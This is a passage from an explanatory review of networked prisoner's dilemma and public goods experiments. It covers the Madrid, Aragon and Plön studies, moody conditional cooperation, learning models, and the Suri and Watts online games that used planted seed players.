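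On both networks, cooperation began at around 60%, fell quickly to about 40% and then drifted down to about 30%. Molina and colleagues give slightly different figures for the two networks together, 50% in the first round and 32% in the last. When reshuffling began, cooperation was already near its final level and changed little. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, calculated the average for each network and phase when they compared these players with language models:

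| Network | Fixed neighbours, 51 rounds | Reshuffled every round, 59 rounds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, 625 players | 36.8% | 29.2% | 7.6 points |
| Network with hubs, 604 players | 40.5% | 32.2% | 8.3 points |

Cooperation settled about ten percentage points higher than in Madrid. This may be because the pupils had fewer neighbours or less money at stake, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The pupils had only 20 seconds to choose, for example, and the computer made about 10% of the choices for them, usually by repeating the pupil's last action. In their 2014 comparison, Grujić and colleagues noted that far more people in Madrid had never cooperated, and could not explain why.

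The experiment in Aragon was also a harder test for the rule that b/c must be greater than k. The payoffs of Traulsen and colleagues had been too low for the rule to predict cooperation. Grujić and Lenaerts use a formula that converts any prisoner's dilemma into an equivalent b/c:

(T + R − P − S) / (T + P − R − S)

For payoffs of 7 and 10, this is 17/3, or about 5.7. The rule therefore did not predict cooperation in Madrid either, where each player had eight neighbours. It did predict cooperation on the lattice in Aragon, where each player had four, but cooperation there still fell to about 30%.

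### How similar the two networks were

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues describe the curves for the two networks as nearly identical and attribute the slightly lower values on the lattice to a small difference in the first rounds. This is plausible because players respond to their neighbours, so an early lead can last. The gap also shrank only slightly, from 3.7 points to 3.0, under reshuffling, which removes any clusters around hubs.

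Their statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. They compared the players' individual cooperation rates on the two networks with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They reported a gap of 0.107 and a probability of 0.995 that chance would produce one at least as large. With samples of 625 and 604 people, that probability would be about 0.002. Their supplement also lists a mean of 0.037 for both networks, about a tenth of the real cooperation rates. The test therefore appears to have compared the bar heights of two histograms, with fewer than thirty bars each, instead of the players' cooperation rates.

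A correct test might well find a difference, but it would not show that the network caused it, because each network had only one group of players and players influence each other. This influence travels one link per round, so one player's choice can affect everyone within four rounds on a four-by-four lattice, but takes 24 rounds to do so on the lattice in Aragon. Distant parts of the large lattice were therefore like separate groups at first, but less so later. Whatever the cause, a gap of three or four points is small compared with the effect of hubs in the earlier simulations.

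The number of neighbours made little difference to individual players either. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found no significant trend on the hub network, although they had too few hubs to say much about players with many links. Molina and colleagues estimated that each additional neighbour was associated with 0.4 to 0.8 points less cooperation, depending on the model, and only the larger estimate differed significantly from zero. Players had about three neighbours on average on the hub network and four on the lattice, so the difference in neighbours would explain less than one point of the gap between the networks.

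The experiment was a less direct test of hubs than of lattices because the pupils did not see their neighbours' total earnings. In the simulations, neighbours copy a cooperating hub because its total earnings are high. The organisers divided each neighbour's payoff by that neighbour's number of links and multiplied it by the player's own number, so that nobody could tell who was a hub.

Suppose a hub cooperates, as do half of its ten neighbours, and earns 35 units. One of its neighbours is a defector with two links, both to cooperators, who earns 20. Judging by total earnings, the defector should copy the hub. But the defector's screen shows earnings per link, and the hub earns less per link than the defector, so cooperating looks worse. The experiment therefore shows that people do not cooperate more on a network with hubs when they cannot see the hubs' total earnings. Showing the totals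 might not have changed much, because Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that differences in payoff per link did not predict players' choices, but they did not test this.

### Reshuffling always came after the first fixed phase

Players in both experiments had watched cooperation decline for about 50 rounds before reshuffling began, and this experience may have lowered cooperation as much as the loss of their neighbours did. Grujić and colleagues left the reshuffled phases out of their 2014 comparison for this reason. Using a separate group for the reshuffled condition would have required organising the whole event a second time.

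The difference between the phases in Aragon was clear but modest. Across both networks, Molina and colleagues found that pupils cooperated in 38.6% of choices with fixed neighbours and 30.7% under reshuffling, a difference of about four choices per person over 51 rounds. The gap between girls and boys was similar, with girls cooperating in 37.5% of choices over the whole experiment and boys in 30.4%. Most of the difference between the phases arose early on. Cooperation was higher in the fixed phase throughout, but the confidence intervals overlapped after the first 20 rounds.

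Much of the low start under reshuffling in Madrid and Aragon was probably due to experience. The best evidence comes from the groups of 16 that Traulsen and colleagues studied, because no group played under both regimes. Their players began at about 70% cooperation with or without reshuffling, so reshuffling does not in itself make newcomers start low. However, the instructions labelled the actions as cooperative and non-cooperative, which may have raised the starting level in both conditions.

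Experience does not explain all of the results, however. In the third phase in Madrid, players had more experience than in the second, but 32% of the 169 players cooperated in the first round, compared with about 20% under reshuffling. Cooperation often jumps when a new game begins, but the reshuffled phase was also a new game and brought no such jump. Most likely, some experienced players were willing to try cooperating again only if their neighbours would stay the same, while others had given up on cooperating. The number of players who never cooperated rose from 15 in the first phase to 38 under reshuffling, and was still 33 when fixed neighbours returned.

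The order of the phases is less of a problem when comparing final levels of cooperation. Experience seems to lower cooperation, so playing the reshuffled phase second should have favoured the fixed network. Even so, cooperation late in the fixed phases was about the same as under reshuffling. Fixed neighbours gave players a reason to cooperate more at the start, but the lattice did not sustain that higher level.

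Cooperation in Aragon had not stopped falling, which is the main uncertainty about the final levels. Molina and colleagues estimated an average decline of 0.3 points per round with fixed neighbours and 0.1 points under reshuffling. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues suggest that the slow decline came from players gradually giving up on cooperating, which their earlier simulations had not allowed for. A longer fixed phase might therefore have ended below 30%.

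The organisers in Aragon could have separated the effect of experience from the effect of reshuffling without recruiting more people. They had two groups of more than 600 people playing at the same time. Both groups could have played on a lattice, one starting with fixed neighbours and the other with reshuffled ones, but the experiment would then have lost its comparison with a network that has hubs.

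## How players answer their neighbours, and why cooperation declines

The organisers in Madrid and Aragon recorded every choice, so researchers could work out how people tended to respond to their neighbours' actions. On average, players responded mainly when they had just cooperated themselves. This habit alone would make cooperation fall from half the players to about a quarter, even if nobody changed the way they played. That calculation does not explain why people respond like this, or why cooperation in Aragon was still declining after 50 rounds.

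### Moody conditional cooperation

Grujić and colleagues sorted the choices in Madrid by the player's own last action and by how many neighbours had cooperated in the last round. They found the same pattern as in Plön, moody conditional cooperation, in which the "mood" is the player's last action. Players who had defected seldom switched to cooperation, however many of their neighbours had cooperated.

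In their 2012 simulations, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues used straight lines fitted to the Madrid data. If x is the share of a player's neighbours who cooperated in the last round, the chance that the player cooperates now is

0.38 + 0.62x after cooperating

0.15 − 0.1x after defecting

When four of the eight neighbours have cooperated, the lines give 69% for a player who also cooperated and 10% for one who defected. With no cooperating neighbours the figures are 38% and 15%. With eight they are 100% and 5%, but there is very little data at this end of the lines, because even when 55% of players cooperate, fewer than one player in a hundred has eight cooperating neighbours.

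Some of the gap between the lines may come from fixed differences between players rather than from mood. Suppose that half the players cooperate 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, whatever happened before. Players who have just cooperated probably belong to the more cooperative half, so on average they cooperate again 68% of the time, compared with 32% for players who have just defected.

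The slopes are better evidence than the gap between the lines that players respond to their neighbours. When Grujić and colleagues shuffled the players' positions in the data at random, the gap remained but the slopes disappeared. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues got the same result in Aragon with a million random arrangements. A general decline in cooperation can also produce a slope, because players and their neighbours cooperate more in the early rounds. In their 2014 comparison, Grujić and colleagues found a slight slope of this kind in the randomised data from the Plön experiment, but it disappeared when they left out the first two rounds.

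Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, count at least five experiments that show this pattern, including one with visitors aged 17 to 87 at a fair in Barcelona. In Aragon, the lines were much the same on the lattice and on the network with hubs, and for players with two, three or four neighbours. In 2012, Grujić, Eke and Cabrales reported that players in groups of two to five also reacted to the previous round, while earlier rounds had no significant effect.

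Grujić and Lenaerts found the pattern whether or not players could see their neighbours' earnings. In their statistical model, having cooperated in the last round raised a player's chance of cooperating by 35 percentage points. Each cooperating neighbour added less than 3 points, or 11 for all four. The model assumes that neighbours have the same effect whether the player last cooperated or defected, so it probably understates their effect on players who have just cooperated.

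The payoffs seem to affect how players respond to their neighbours. Among players who had just cooperated, cooperation rose much more steeply with the number of cooperating neighbours in the Plön experiment than in Madrid or Aragon. Players surrounded by defectors also cooperated far less often in Plön. They earned less by cooperating than by defecting there, but the same either way in the other two experiments, although the instructions also differed.

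Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, found a different version of the pattern. They had 100 people play 20 rounds in groups of four, with the payoffs of a donation game in which the benefit b was twice the cost c. Players cooperated more when the others had cooperated, even if they had just defected. Their own last action shifted their overall level of cooperation but did not significantly change how strongly they responded to the others.

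In the weak game, unlike the donation game, players gain more by defecting when more of their neighbours cooperate, which might explain why the line after defecting did not rise in Madrid or Aragon. But payoffs cannot be the whole explanation, because the line sloped slightly downwards in Plön, where the gain from defecting was the same however many neighbours cooperated.

### What happens to the response under reshuffling

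People may cooperate with cooperative neighbours to keep them cooperating. If so, they should stop responding when their neighbours change every round. In the reshuffled phase in Madrid, the response of players who had just cooperated reversed, and they were less likely to cooperate again when more of their neighbours had cooperated. These players had already been through a phase with fixed neighbours, which may have affected their behaviour. Horita and colleagues avoided this problem in a donation game by assigning each person to only one of the two conditions. Players responded to the others' cooperation when the groups stayed the same, but not when the groups changed every round.

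The results from Plön do not fit this pattern, since players there responded equally in both conditions. Group size may be the reason. A reshuffled player in Plön saw what four of the 15 others had done, which is a fair guide to how the next four neighbours will act, whereas players in Madrid saw eight of 168. A player in Plön who wanted to cooperate about as much as other people did could sensibly use this information even though the neighbours had changed.

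This wish to keep pace with others may also explain a second result of Horita and colleagues. The same people played a public goods game, choosing how much of 25 units to put into a common pool. Even when the groups changed every round, people's contributions rose with what others had contributed, though the correlation dropped from 0.55 to 0.21. So direct reciprocity, which means returning good or bad treatment to the same people, is probably only part of the response.

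### Types of player

Some players did not respond to their neighbours. Grujić and colleagues divided the 169 players in Madrid into five types, separately for each phase. "Pure" players always chose the same action, and "mostly" players chose one action more than two-thirds of the time, regardless of how many neighbours cooperated. They counted everyone else as conditional cooperators.

| Phase | Conditional cooperators | Pure defectors | Mostly defectors | Pure cooperators | Mostly cooperators |
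|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed neighbours, first phase | 125 | 15 | 26 | 1 | 2 |
| Reshuffled every round | 92 | 38 | 36 | 1 | 2 |
| Fixed neighbours, last phase | 91 | 33 | 36 | 6 | 3 |

Under reshuffling, there were 33 fewer conditional cooperators and 33 more players who always or mostly defected. When fixed neighbours returned, the number of conditional cooperators did not recover. Players could again retaliate against a neighbour, so the futility of retaliation under reshuffling cannot explain why so many still defected. They had probably learned to expect little cooperation from the others.

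The count of conditional cooperators is less certain than it looks, because this type includes everyone who did not fit another type. Even a player who chose at random would be counted. Cimini and Sánchez considered the data on single players too noisy to fit a pair of lines to each person, so the lines describe groups and may describe few individuals.

The mix of types has little effect on the average cooperation rate. When Grujić and colleagues simulated 169 identical players who all followed the fitted lines, cooperation settled at 28% for the first fixed phase and 22% for the last. With the five types in their real proportions, it settled at 28% and 23%. The types had more effect on how much players differed from one another. Identical players earned similar amounts and cooperated about equally often, whereas the real players varied much more.

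Grujić and colleagues also found that the types earned about the same in their simulations, and took this as a reason why the types could coexist. But in all three lattice experiments in the 2014 comparison, players who cooperated more earned less. The fitted line for Madrid's first phase implies that someone who never cooperated earned more than someone who always did, by 64% of average earnings. Players who noticed this had a good reason to defect more.

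### The decline as a simple calculation

A calculation with invented round numbers shows how these responses make cooperation fall. Let x be the cooperation rate in the last round, and suppose that every player sees this share of cooperators among their neighbours. Players who have just cooperated do so again with a probability of 0.3 + 0.5x, and players who have just defected switch to cooperation with a probability of 0.2 − 0.1x. The cooperation rate in the next round is then

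x(0.3 + 0.5x) + (1 − x)(0.2 − 0.1x) = 0.2 + 0.6x²

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

If 55 of 100 players cooperate in the first round, each has a 57.5% chance of doing so again, so about 32 continue and 23 stop. Six or seven of the 45 defectors (14.5%) switch to cooperation, so the next round has about 38 cooperators. The number keeps falling until it reaches 23, when about 14 players stop cooperating in each round and 14 others start. If everyone defected at first, cooperation would rise to the same level.

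Cooperation declines in this example because it starts above the level that the players' responses can sustain, even though nobody learns anything or becomes more selfish. The lines fitted in Madrid give the equation 0.15 + 0.13x + 0.72x², under which cooperation settles at 21%, close to the 20% that Grujić and colleagues observed. By this equation, universal cooperation would also last, but a single defection would set off a decline.

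The final level of cooperation depends heavily on the height of the lines. In the invented example, adding 0.2 to the chance that a player who has just cooperated does so again would raise the final level from 23% to 33%. Cooperation does not always fall steeply when players follow the moody pattern. Jung and Hoey (2017), in *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated 169 agents that try to act in line with widely shared feelings about people and actions, for example that a friend collaborates. These agents showed moody conditional cooperation in more than two-thirds of the settings but remained much more cooperative than people.

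However, cooperation falls faster in the calculation than it did in the experiments. With the Madrid lines, calculated cooperation comes within one point of its final level after six rounds, but actual cooperation took about 25 rounds to level off in Madrid and was still falling after 50 in Aragon. The players' responses may have changed during the game, or differences between players that the averages hide may have slowed the decline.

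### Why the shape of the network drops out

The calculation also leaves out the network. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues tested whether this matters by simulating 10,000 players, some of them stubborn cooperators or defectors and the rest moody conditional cooperators. The final cooperation rate was practically the same on all their networks and in the well-mixed population, and an equation like the one above predicted it accurately.

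This happens because a player's chance of cooperating rises in a straight line with the share of neighbours who cooperate. Suppose 30% of players cooperate. Under the invented numbers, a cooperator with two neighbours has a 30% chance of cooperating again if neither neighbour cooperates, 55% if one does and 80% if both do. The average, weighted by how often each case occurs, is 45%. A hub with 16 neighbours nearly always sees a share close to 30%, and its average chance is also 45%. The number of neighbours affects how much a player's chance varies from round to round, but not its average.

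The network could still raise cooperation slightly if cooperators had more cooperating neighbours than defectors do. If the share of cooperating neighbours were always 10 percentage points higher for cooperators than for the average player, cooperation in the invented example would settle at 25% instead of 23%. The increase would be small because only a quarter of players would have the extra cooperating neighbours, and each additional point would raise their chance of cooperating by half a point. In Nowak and May's simulations, by contrast, a cooperator whose neighbour had earned the most by cooperating was certain to cooperate again.

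The shape of the network affected how earnings were spread among the players and, on smaller networks, slightly influenced the first few rounds. The result also depends on players' cooperation changing in a straight line with the share of their neighbours who cooperate. People who cooperated only when at least half their neighbours did would respond differently on different networks, because two neighbours are much more likely than sixteen to reach that share by chance.

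A more important limitation is that the payoffs enter the simulations only through the height and slope of the lines. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues note that they could not explore other payoffs, because nobody knew how the lines depend on them. Their result therefore shows that the network's shape does not matter for people who respond as the players in Madrid did. It does not show whether people with a larger benefit from cooperating, or fewer neighbours, would respond the same way.

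### Do neighbours' earnings matter?

If players responded to what their neighbours earned, the shape of the network would matter again, as it did in the early simulations. The experiments had already given little support to the idea that people copy their best-paid neighbour. Grujić and colleagues also examined a less rigid kind of copying in 2014, known as the Fermi rule. A player picks a neighbour at random and copies that neighbour's action with a probability of

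1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

where d is the neighbour's payoff minus the player's own and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The player is more likely to copy a neighbour who earned more, but sometimes copies one who earned less.

The rule fitted the Plön data well, as Traulsen and colleagues had found, but it fitted the choices in Madrid and Aragon poorly. Even the good fit may be misleading, because a player's earnings depend on how many neighbours cooperate. In Plön, a cooperator with four defecting neighbours earned nothing, while each of those neighbours earned at least 7 units. A cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earned 9 units, and the one defecting neighbour earned between 7 and 16. Large gaps in earnings therefore tend to occur where few neighbours cooperate, so a player who stops cooperating because the neighbours defect will seem to be responding to the gap.

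To separate the two explanations, Grujić and colleagues compared only players who had the same number of cooperating neighbours. Among these players, the size of the payoff gap no longer affected whether they switched. The researchers then simulated moody conditional cooperators who ignored earnings, and their choices appeared to follow the Fermi rule. Simulated players who did follow the Fermi rule did not show the moody pattern. Moody conditional cooperation is therefore the only one of the two explanations that can account for both observations.

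In Aragon, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues likewise found that the largest difference in payoff per link within a neighbourhood did not predict a player's next action. These tests might have missed a weak effect like the one Grujić and Lenaerts found in 2020, but that effect did not raise cooperation.

None of this means that payoffs in general are irrelevant. A player's own earnings may matter a great deal.

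### Giving up

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues suggest that some conditional cooperators in Aragon gradually gave up. This would be a looser form of the "grim" strategy, which cooperates until someone defects and then always defects. They report, in support, that the number of players whose recent cooperation was below a given level kept growing, whichever level the researchers chose. But this would also happen if all the players kept responding as before and cooperated less because their neighbours did, so it is weak evidence that anyone gave up.

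Grujić and colleagues had looked for the same change in Madrid by comparing the first 20 rounds of each fixed phase with the last 20. They reasoned that players who were learning to defect would become less likely to cooperate again after cooperating. This did not happen in either phase. The only clear change was that players in the first phase became less likely to return to cooperation after defecting. They concluded that, apart from this small effect, players were not following a grim strategy or learning to defect.

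This test could easily miss players who gave up completely. Players who never cooperate again do not affect the line after cooperating, which describes only those who still cooperate. They do lower the line after defecting, which fell in the first phase. The Madrid data are therefore compatible with some players giving up early.

A small, steady increase in such players would be enough to explain the gradual decline in Aragon. If a fifth of the players in the invented example became permanent defectors over 50 rounds, the final cooperation rate would drop from 23% to 18%, or about 0.1 percentage points per round. Molina and colleagues estimated a decline of the same size in Aragon's reshuffled phase. To test this explanation, researchers would need to check whether individual players who stopped cooperating ever started again.

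### Learning from one's own earnings

Players may also cooperate less because cooperating has earned them little. In reinforcement learning, people repeat actions that earned them at least as much as they hoped for and avoid those that earned less. They need not consider what their neighbours did or earned.

Cimini and Sánchez compared this with other ways players might adjust. Each of their 1,000 simulated players started with their own random pair of lines and could change them after every round. In some simulations, players copied the lines of a neighbour, usually one who had earned more. The final cooperation rate then depended on the network and was often zero. Usually only one pair of lines survived, and it was a different pair each time. When players instead shifted their lines towards the best reply to their neighbours' last choices, everybody ended up defecting.

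Only reinforcement learning led to a stable result that resembled the experiments. Cooperation settled near 30% on a lattice, on a network with hubs and in a mixed population, and the lines describing how players responded to their neighbours came to resemble those fitted to real players. Adding players who always defected lowered cooperation, to 25% when they made up a fifth of the population, but did not change how the others responded.

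The payoffs help explain the 30% figure. Players in these simulations earned 1 per neighbour for mutual cooperation, 1.5 for defecting on a cooperator, 0 for mutual defection and −0.5 for cooperating with a defector, and they were satisfied if they averaged more than 0.5. A cooperator is therefore satisfied only if more than two-thirds of the neighbours cooperate, while a defector is satisfied if more than one-third do. When half the players cooperate, most defectors are satisfied and most cooperators are not, so cooperation falls. Once it drops below a third, defectors are dissatisfied too, and some of them try cooperating.

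These players began with moody lines and learned only how high and how steep to make them. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (Ezaki, Horita and colleagues, 2016) showed that the lines can also emerge without being built in. Each player in that model had only an intended chance of cooperating, which rose or fell after each round depending on the player's earnings. Players earned 3 per neighbour for mutual cooperation, 5 for defecting on a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and nothing for cooperating with a defector. The table applies the model's formula to a player who starts with an intended chance of 50% and hopes to earn 0.5 per neighbour.

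| Last round | Earnings per neighbour | New intended chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, and no neighbour did | 0 | 40% |
| Cooperated, and so did all four neighbours | 3 | 88% |
| Defected, and so did all four neighbours | 1 | 40% |
| Defected, and all four neighbours cooperated | 5 | 3% |

Cooperating neighbours raise the payoff of either action, so they encourage cooperators to keep cooperating and defectors to keep defecting. This looks like moody conditional cooperation, although these players never look at their neighbours' choices. In the full simulations, players who had just defected cooperated about as often, or only slightly less often, when more of their neighbours had cooperated. Most of them probably already had a low intended chance of cooperating, which left little room for a fall. Cooperation started at 50% and took about 20 rounds to level off, which was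 much closer to the pace in Madrid than the calculation with fixed responses was.

It is less clear how well this explains human behaviour, because this kind of model can fit the data under very different assumptions about how much players hope to earn, which makes it hard to prove wrong. Cimini and Sánchez put this amount between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Ezaki and colleagues needed it to be below the payoff for mutual defection, so that defectors were always satisfied. When Horita and colleagues fitted a similar model to real choices, the amount was lower than the smallest payoff in the game, which would mean that players were satisfied with every outcome.

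Ezaki and colleagues also assumed that players do the opposite of what they intend 20% of the time. Someone who always intends to defect would therefore cooperate in about one round out of five, so the average cooperation rate would stay at about 20% or higher. Without such mistakes, players who are always satisfied with defecting could stop cooperating altogether, as they did in one of Cimini and Sánchez's mixed populations. However, Ezaki and colleagues reported that their cooperation rates changed little when they varied the number of mistakes.

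Horita and colleagues compared the models on their own data. In the donation game, two learning models described players' choices about as well as moody conditional cooperation when groups were fixed, and better when groups were reshuffled. In the public goods game with fixed groups, moody conditional cooperation did slightly better. But they fitted the models separately to each condition, so the learning models did not have to predict the difference between fixed and reshuffled groups. A player who reacts only to their own earnings should respond to cooperative neighbours whether or not those neighbours will still be there in the next round. Players in the donation game responded only when groups stayed the same, which suggests that they considered the future as well as their past earnings.

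The two explanations are difficult to tell apart because a player's earnings reveal how many neighbours cooperated. Realpe-Gómez, Andrighetto and colleagues (2016), in *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior*, point out this ambiguity and call for experiments that avoid it. Experimenters could, for example, add a random bonus or penalty to each player's earnings. People who learn from their earnings would react to these changes, while people who respond to their neighbours would ignore them.

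In *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, Ezaki and Masuda (2017) used a learning model to explain why some fixed networks raise cooperation and others do not. Explaining this difference would be a more demanding test of the model than reproducing moody conditional cooperation.

### Conformity, expectations and confusion

Realpe-Gómez and colleagues explain the decline as a conflict between the wish to earn money and the wish to follow a norm. Each simulated player has a drive to cooperate, which changes after every round and gradually fades. In the weak game, the selfish part of the change is −3 times the share of cooperating neighbours, because that is what the player gives up per neighbour by cooperating. The other part reflects how strongly the player feels the norm. It rises if the player has just cooperated, because people like to be consistent, and with the share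 of neighbours who cooperated, especially if the player did too.

With suitable settings, the model reproduces the fall in cooperation from about 60% to 35% in Aragon and the wide variation in how often players cooperated. The learning models had not achieved this much with those data, but Realpe-Gómez and colleagues chose the settings to fit the same experiment. They also built in the assumption that neighbours affect players more after those players have cooperated, so the model's moody curves are not evidence for the model. A fairer test would be to use the settings from Aragon to predict the results of another experiment, such as the one in Madrid.

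In the model, people who have cooperated want to keep seeing themselves as cooperators, and people who have defected no longer feel bound by the norm. This could explain the gap between the lines without reference to earnings. The model also predicts that cooperation would change if organisers made the norm more noticeable, even at the same payoffs. The wording of the Plön instructions may have made it more noticeable, but cooperation there still fell faster and further than in Madrid or Aragon.

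Players could also be willing to cooperate but expect too little of others. Suppose a player wants to cooperate only if at least half the neighbours will. After a round in which three of the eight cooperated, the player expects the same again and defects. The neighbours then see one fewer cooperator and may lower their own expectations. Cooperation could collapse in this way among people who would all have preferred to keep cooperating. The lines fitted to players' choices cannot distinguish this from a simple reaction to the last round, because players' expectations probably depend on what they have just seen. The questionnaire in Madrid asked players whether they had taken their neighbours' actions into account, but not what they expected their neighbours to do next. Organisers could ask players what they expect before each round and test whether the answers predict choices better than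 the last round does.

Another possibility is that people cooperate at first because they do not understand the game, and defect once they realise that defecting pays more. The organisers in Madrid and Aragon tried to prevent this with a tutorial that included questions about the payoffs, though people can answer a few questions correctly without grasping the dilemma. If confusion were the main cause, cooperation should also decline in pairs, where defecting pays more in each round too. But in the pairs studied by Grujić, Eke and Cabrales, cooperation dropped at first and then climbed above 80%. Players who understood the game better had apparently learned that cooperating with a single partner pays in the long run. Confusion could still explain some of the cooperation in the first few rounds and some of the 20% that remained in Madrid.

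## Planted neighbours: online tests of neighbourhood composition

Players in Madrid and Aragon who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. It is hard to tell from such data how much the neighbours caused this, because players also influenced their neighbours, and someone who cooperated steadily may have encouraged them to cooperate. Suri and Watts avoided this problem by planting seed players, which were computer-run players whose action never changed, in some of their networks.

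### A public goods game on a network

Suri and Watts ran 113 games on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and published the results in 2011. Forty of the games were preliminary tests. The other 73 each had 24 players on a fixed network, with five neighbours per player, and lasted ten rounds. In every round, a player received 10 points and chose how many of them, from 0 to 10, to contribute to a project shared with the neighbours. A player who contributed x points earned

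10 − x + 0.4 × (x + the neighbours' total contributions)

For each point contributed, the player lost 0.6 points, because 0.4 came back, and each of the five neighbours gained 0.4. Each player would earn 24 points per round if everyone contributed everything and 10 if nobody contributed.

This is a donation game in which players can also contribute intermediate amounts. If they could choose only 0 or 10, a player who contributed 10 would lose 6 points, or 1.2 per neighbour, and give each neighbour 4. About 70% of first-round contributions were 0 or 10.

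The ratio b/c was therefore about 3.3, and each player had five neighbours, so the rule that b/c must exceed k did not predict that cooperation would survive. Suri and Watts were instead testing whether people who cooperate when others do encourage one another more if their neighbours are also linked to each other. Players saw what each neighbour had contributed but not what the neighbours had earned, so they could not copy the highest earner.

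### Gathering 24 people online

People on Mechanical Turk usually work alone and at different times. When Suri and Watts first advertised a game for 24 players, it filled so slowly that people left. They then ran games for four people and invited those players to join a panel, which grew to 152 members. The evening before a session, they sent the panel the starting times. The first 24 people to read the instructions and pass a quiz got a place and waited on a holding page until the game was full.

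If someone missed a round, the computer repeated their last contribution. Suri and Watts kept a game only if people had made at least 90% of the contributions themselves. The games cost about $1.50 per person.

Suri and Watts ran 24 games in groups of four, with the same rules as an earlier laboratory experiment, to check whether people playing at home for small sums behave differently from students in a laboratory. Contributions were very similar in the two settings. Halving the payment per point from one cent to half a cent also made little difference.

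The small panel is a bigger concern. The 73 network games had 1,552 places for people, so panel members played about ten games each on average, and some played as many as 40. The games are therefore not fully independent. Suri and Watts found that experienced players contributed about as much as new ones, and that contributions in games without seeds were slightly higher at the end of the study than at the start. The panel had apparently not learned to defect, but members may still have carried expectations from one game to the next.

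### Five network shapes

The five networks differed in how many of a player's neighbours were linked to each other. In the most interlinked network, the players formed four separate groups of six, and everyone in a group was linked to everyone else in it. Suri and Watts swapped a few links to join the groups into two pairs, and swapped others to join all four into a ring. They moved some of the ring's links at random to make a small-world network. The last network was entirely random, and only 9% of the possible links between a player's neighbours were present.

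In 23 games without seed players, contributions declined similarly on all five networks, which did not differ significantly in any round. Even in the round with the clearest difference, chance alone would have produced one at least as large 17% of the time. As in Cassar's experiment, games that started with higher contributions tended to stay higher. The small differences between networks shrank further when Suri and Watts shifted the contribution curves to the same starting point.

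Suri and Watts ran only three or four games on each network, except for the ring of groups, which had eight. They added games there because two unusually generous ones had made the average very uncertain. With so few games, they could have missed a moderate effect, as Cassar could have with eleven. They would probably have detected a large effect of the kind found in simulations.

### Seed players spread across the network

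In the next 30 games, four of the 24 players were seeds. In some games they contributed 10 points every round, and in the others they contributed nothing. On four of the networks, Suri and Watts placed the seeds so that every person had exactly one seed as a neighbour. This was not quite possible on the random network, where two people had two seeds as neighbours and two had none.

Seeds that contributed everything raised the contributions of the other 20 players on every network, and seeds that contributed nothing lowered them. The researchers had fixed the seeds' behaviour in advance, so their neighbours cannot have influenced it, and the difference in contributions is good evidence that people respond to their neighbours.

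Suri and Watts also calculated how many extra points the other 20 players contributed for each extra point from the seeds:

| Network | Share of neighbour pairs that are linked | Games without seeds | Games with contributing seeds | Extra points from others per extra point from seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | 100% | 4 | 3 | 1.04 |
| Paired groups | 80% | 3 | 2 | 1.09 |
| Ring of groups | 60% | 8 | 4 | 1.38 |
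| Small world | 41% | 4 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Random | 9% | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |

The return did not rise steadily with the number of linked neighbours, but two to four games per network are too few to conclude much from the differences. On average, the other players together contributed about one extra point for each extra point from the seeds. There were five people for every seed, so each person contributed about 0.2 points more for every extra point from the seed next to them.

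Some of that increase came indirectly, because a person's other four neighbours were also next to a seed and contributed more. If people responded equally to all five neighbours, a response of 0.11 points per neighbour would produce a total increase of 0.2. This rough estimate suggests that any single neighbour has a modest influence.

### Seed players in pairs

Suri and Watts ran another 20 games to see whether cooperation spreads beyond direct neighbours. They again used four seeds that always contributed 10 points, but placed them in two adjacent pairs. Some people had two seeds as neighbours, while others were linked to a seed only through another person. This arrangement was not possible in the network of separate groups, so these games used the other four networks.

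People next to two seeds contributed more than people in games without seeds, but less than people next to one seed in the earlier games. Suri and Watts suggest that too many full contributors tempt others to free-ride. But keeping all 10 points always earned a player 6 more than contributing them, no matter how much the neighbours contributed. People may instead have felt that their neighbours were already contributing enough, or noticed that two of them kept contributing whatever anyone else did.

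The comparison is flawed because some of the other neighbours of people next to two seeds were not next to a seed themselves, whereas in the earlier games all the other neighbours of a person next to a seed were. Those neighbours may have been less generous, so the second seed should have less than doubled the effect. It should still have raised contributions somewhat if people responded to each seed equally.

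People two steps from a pair of seeds contributed slightly less than people in the same positions in games without seeds. Suri and Watts concluded that cooperation did not spread that far, but a small spread would have been hard to detect. If each seed contributed 5 points more than the person it replaced, and people contributed 0.11 points more for each extra point from a neighbour, someone next to two seeds would contribute about 1.1 points more. Someone linked to that person would contribute only about 0.12 points more, and even three such links would add less than 0.4 points out of 10.

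To raise contributions with seeds, it is therefore better to spread them out. Four separate seeds with five links each have 20 links to people. If the seeds are placed in linked pairs, one of each seed's links goes to the other seed, which leaves 16.

### Why linked neighbours cancel out

Suri and Watts compared pairs of people and found that two linked people contributed more similar amounts than two unlinked people. Sharing a seed as a neighbour made linked people more similar still. These linked neighbours kept one another's contributions up if the seed contributed everything and down if it contributed nothing.

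An example with invented numbers shows why the two effects cancel. Suppose everyone contributes the average of what their neighbours contributed in the last round. Half of the 24 players start at 7 points and half at 3. If the generous players are in separate groups from the others, they stay at 7 and the others stay at 3. On a random network, people see both kinds of neighbour, and everyone ends up near 5. The average contribution is 5 points in both cases.

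If people matched their neighbours this closely, however, some groups would become far more generous than others. Suri and Watts found that groups differed by about the same amount on every network. One neighbour's influence was probably also too weak to build up much in ten rounds.

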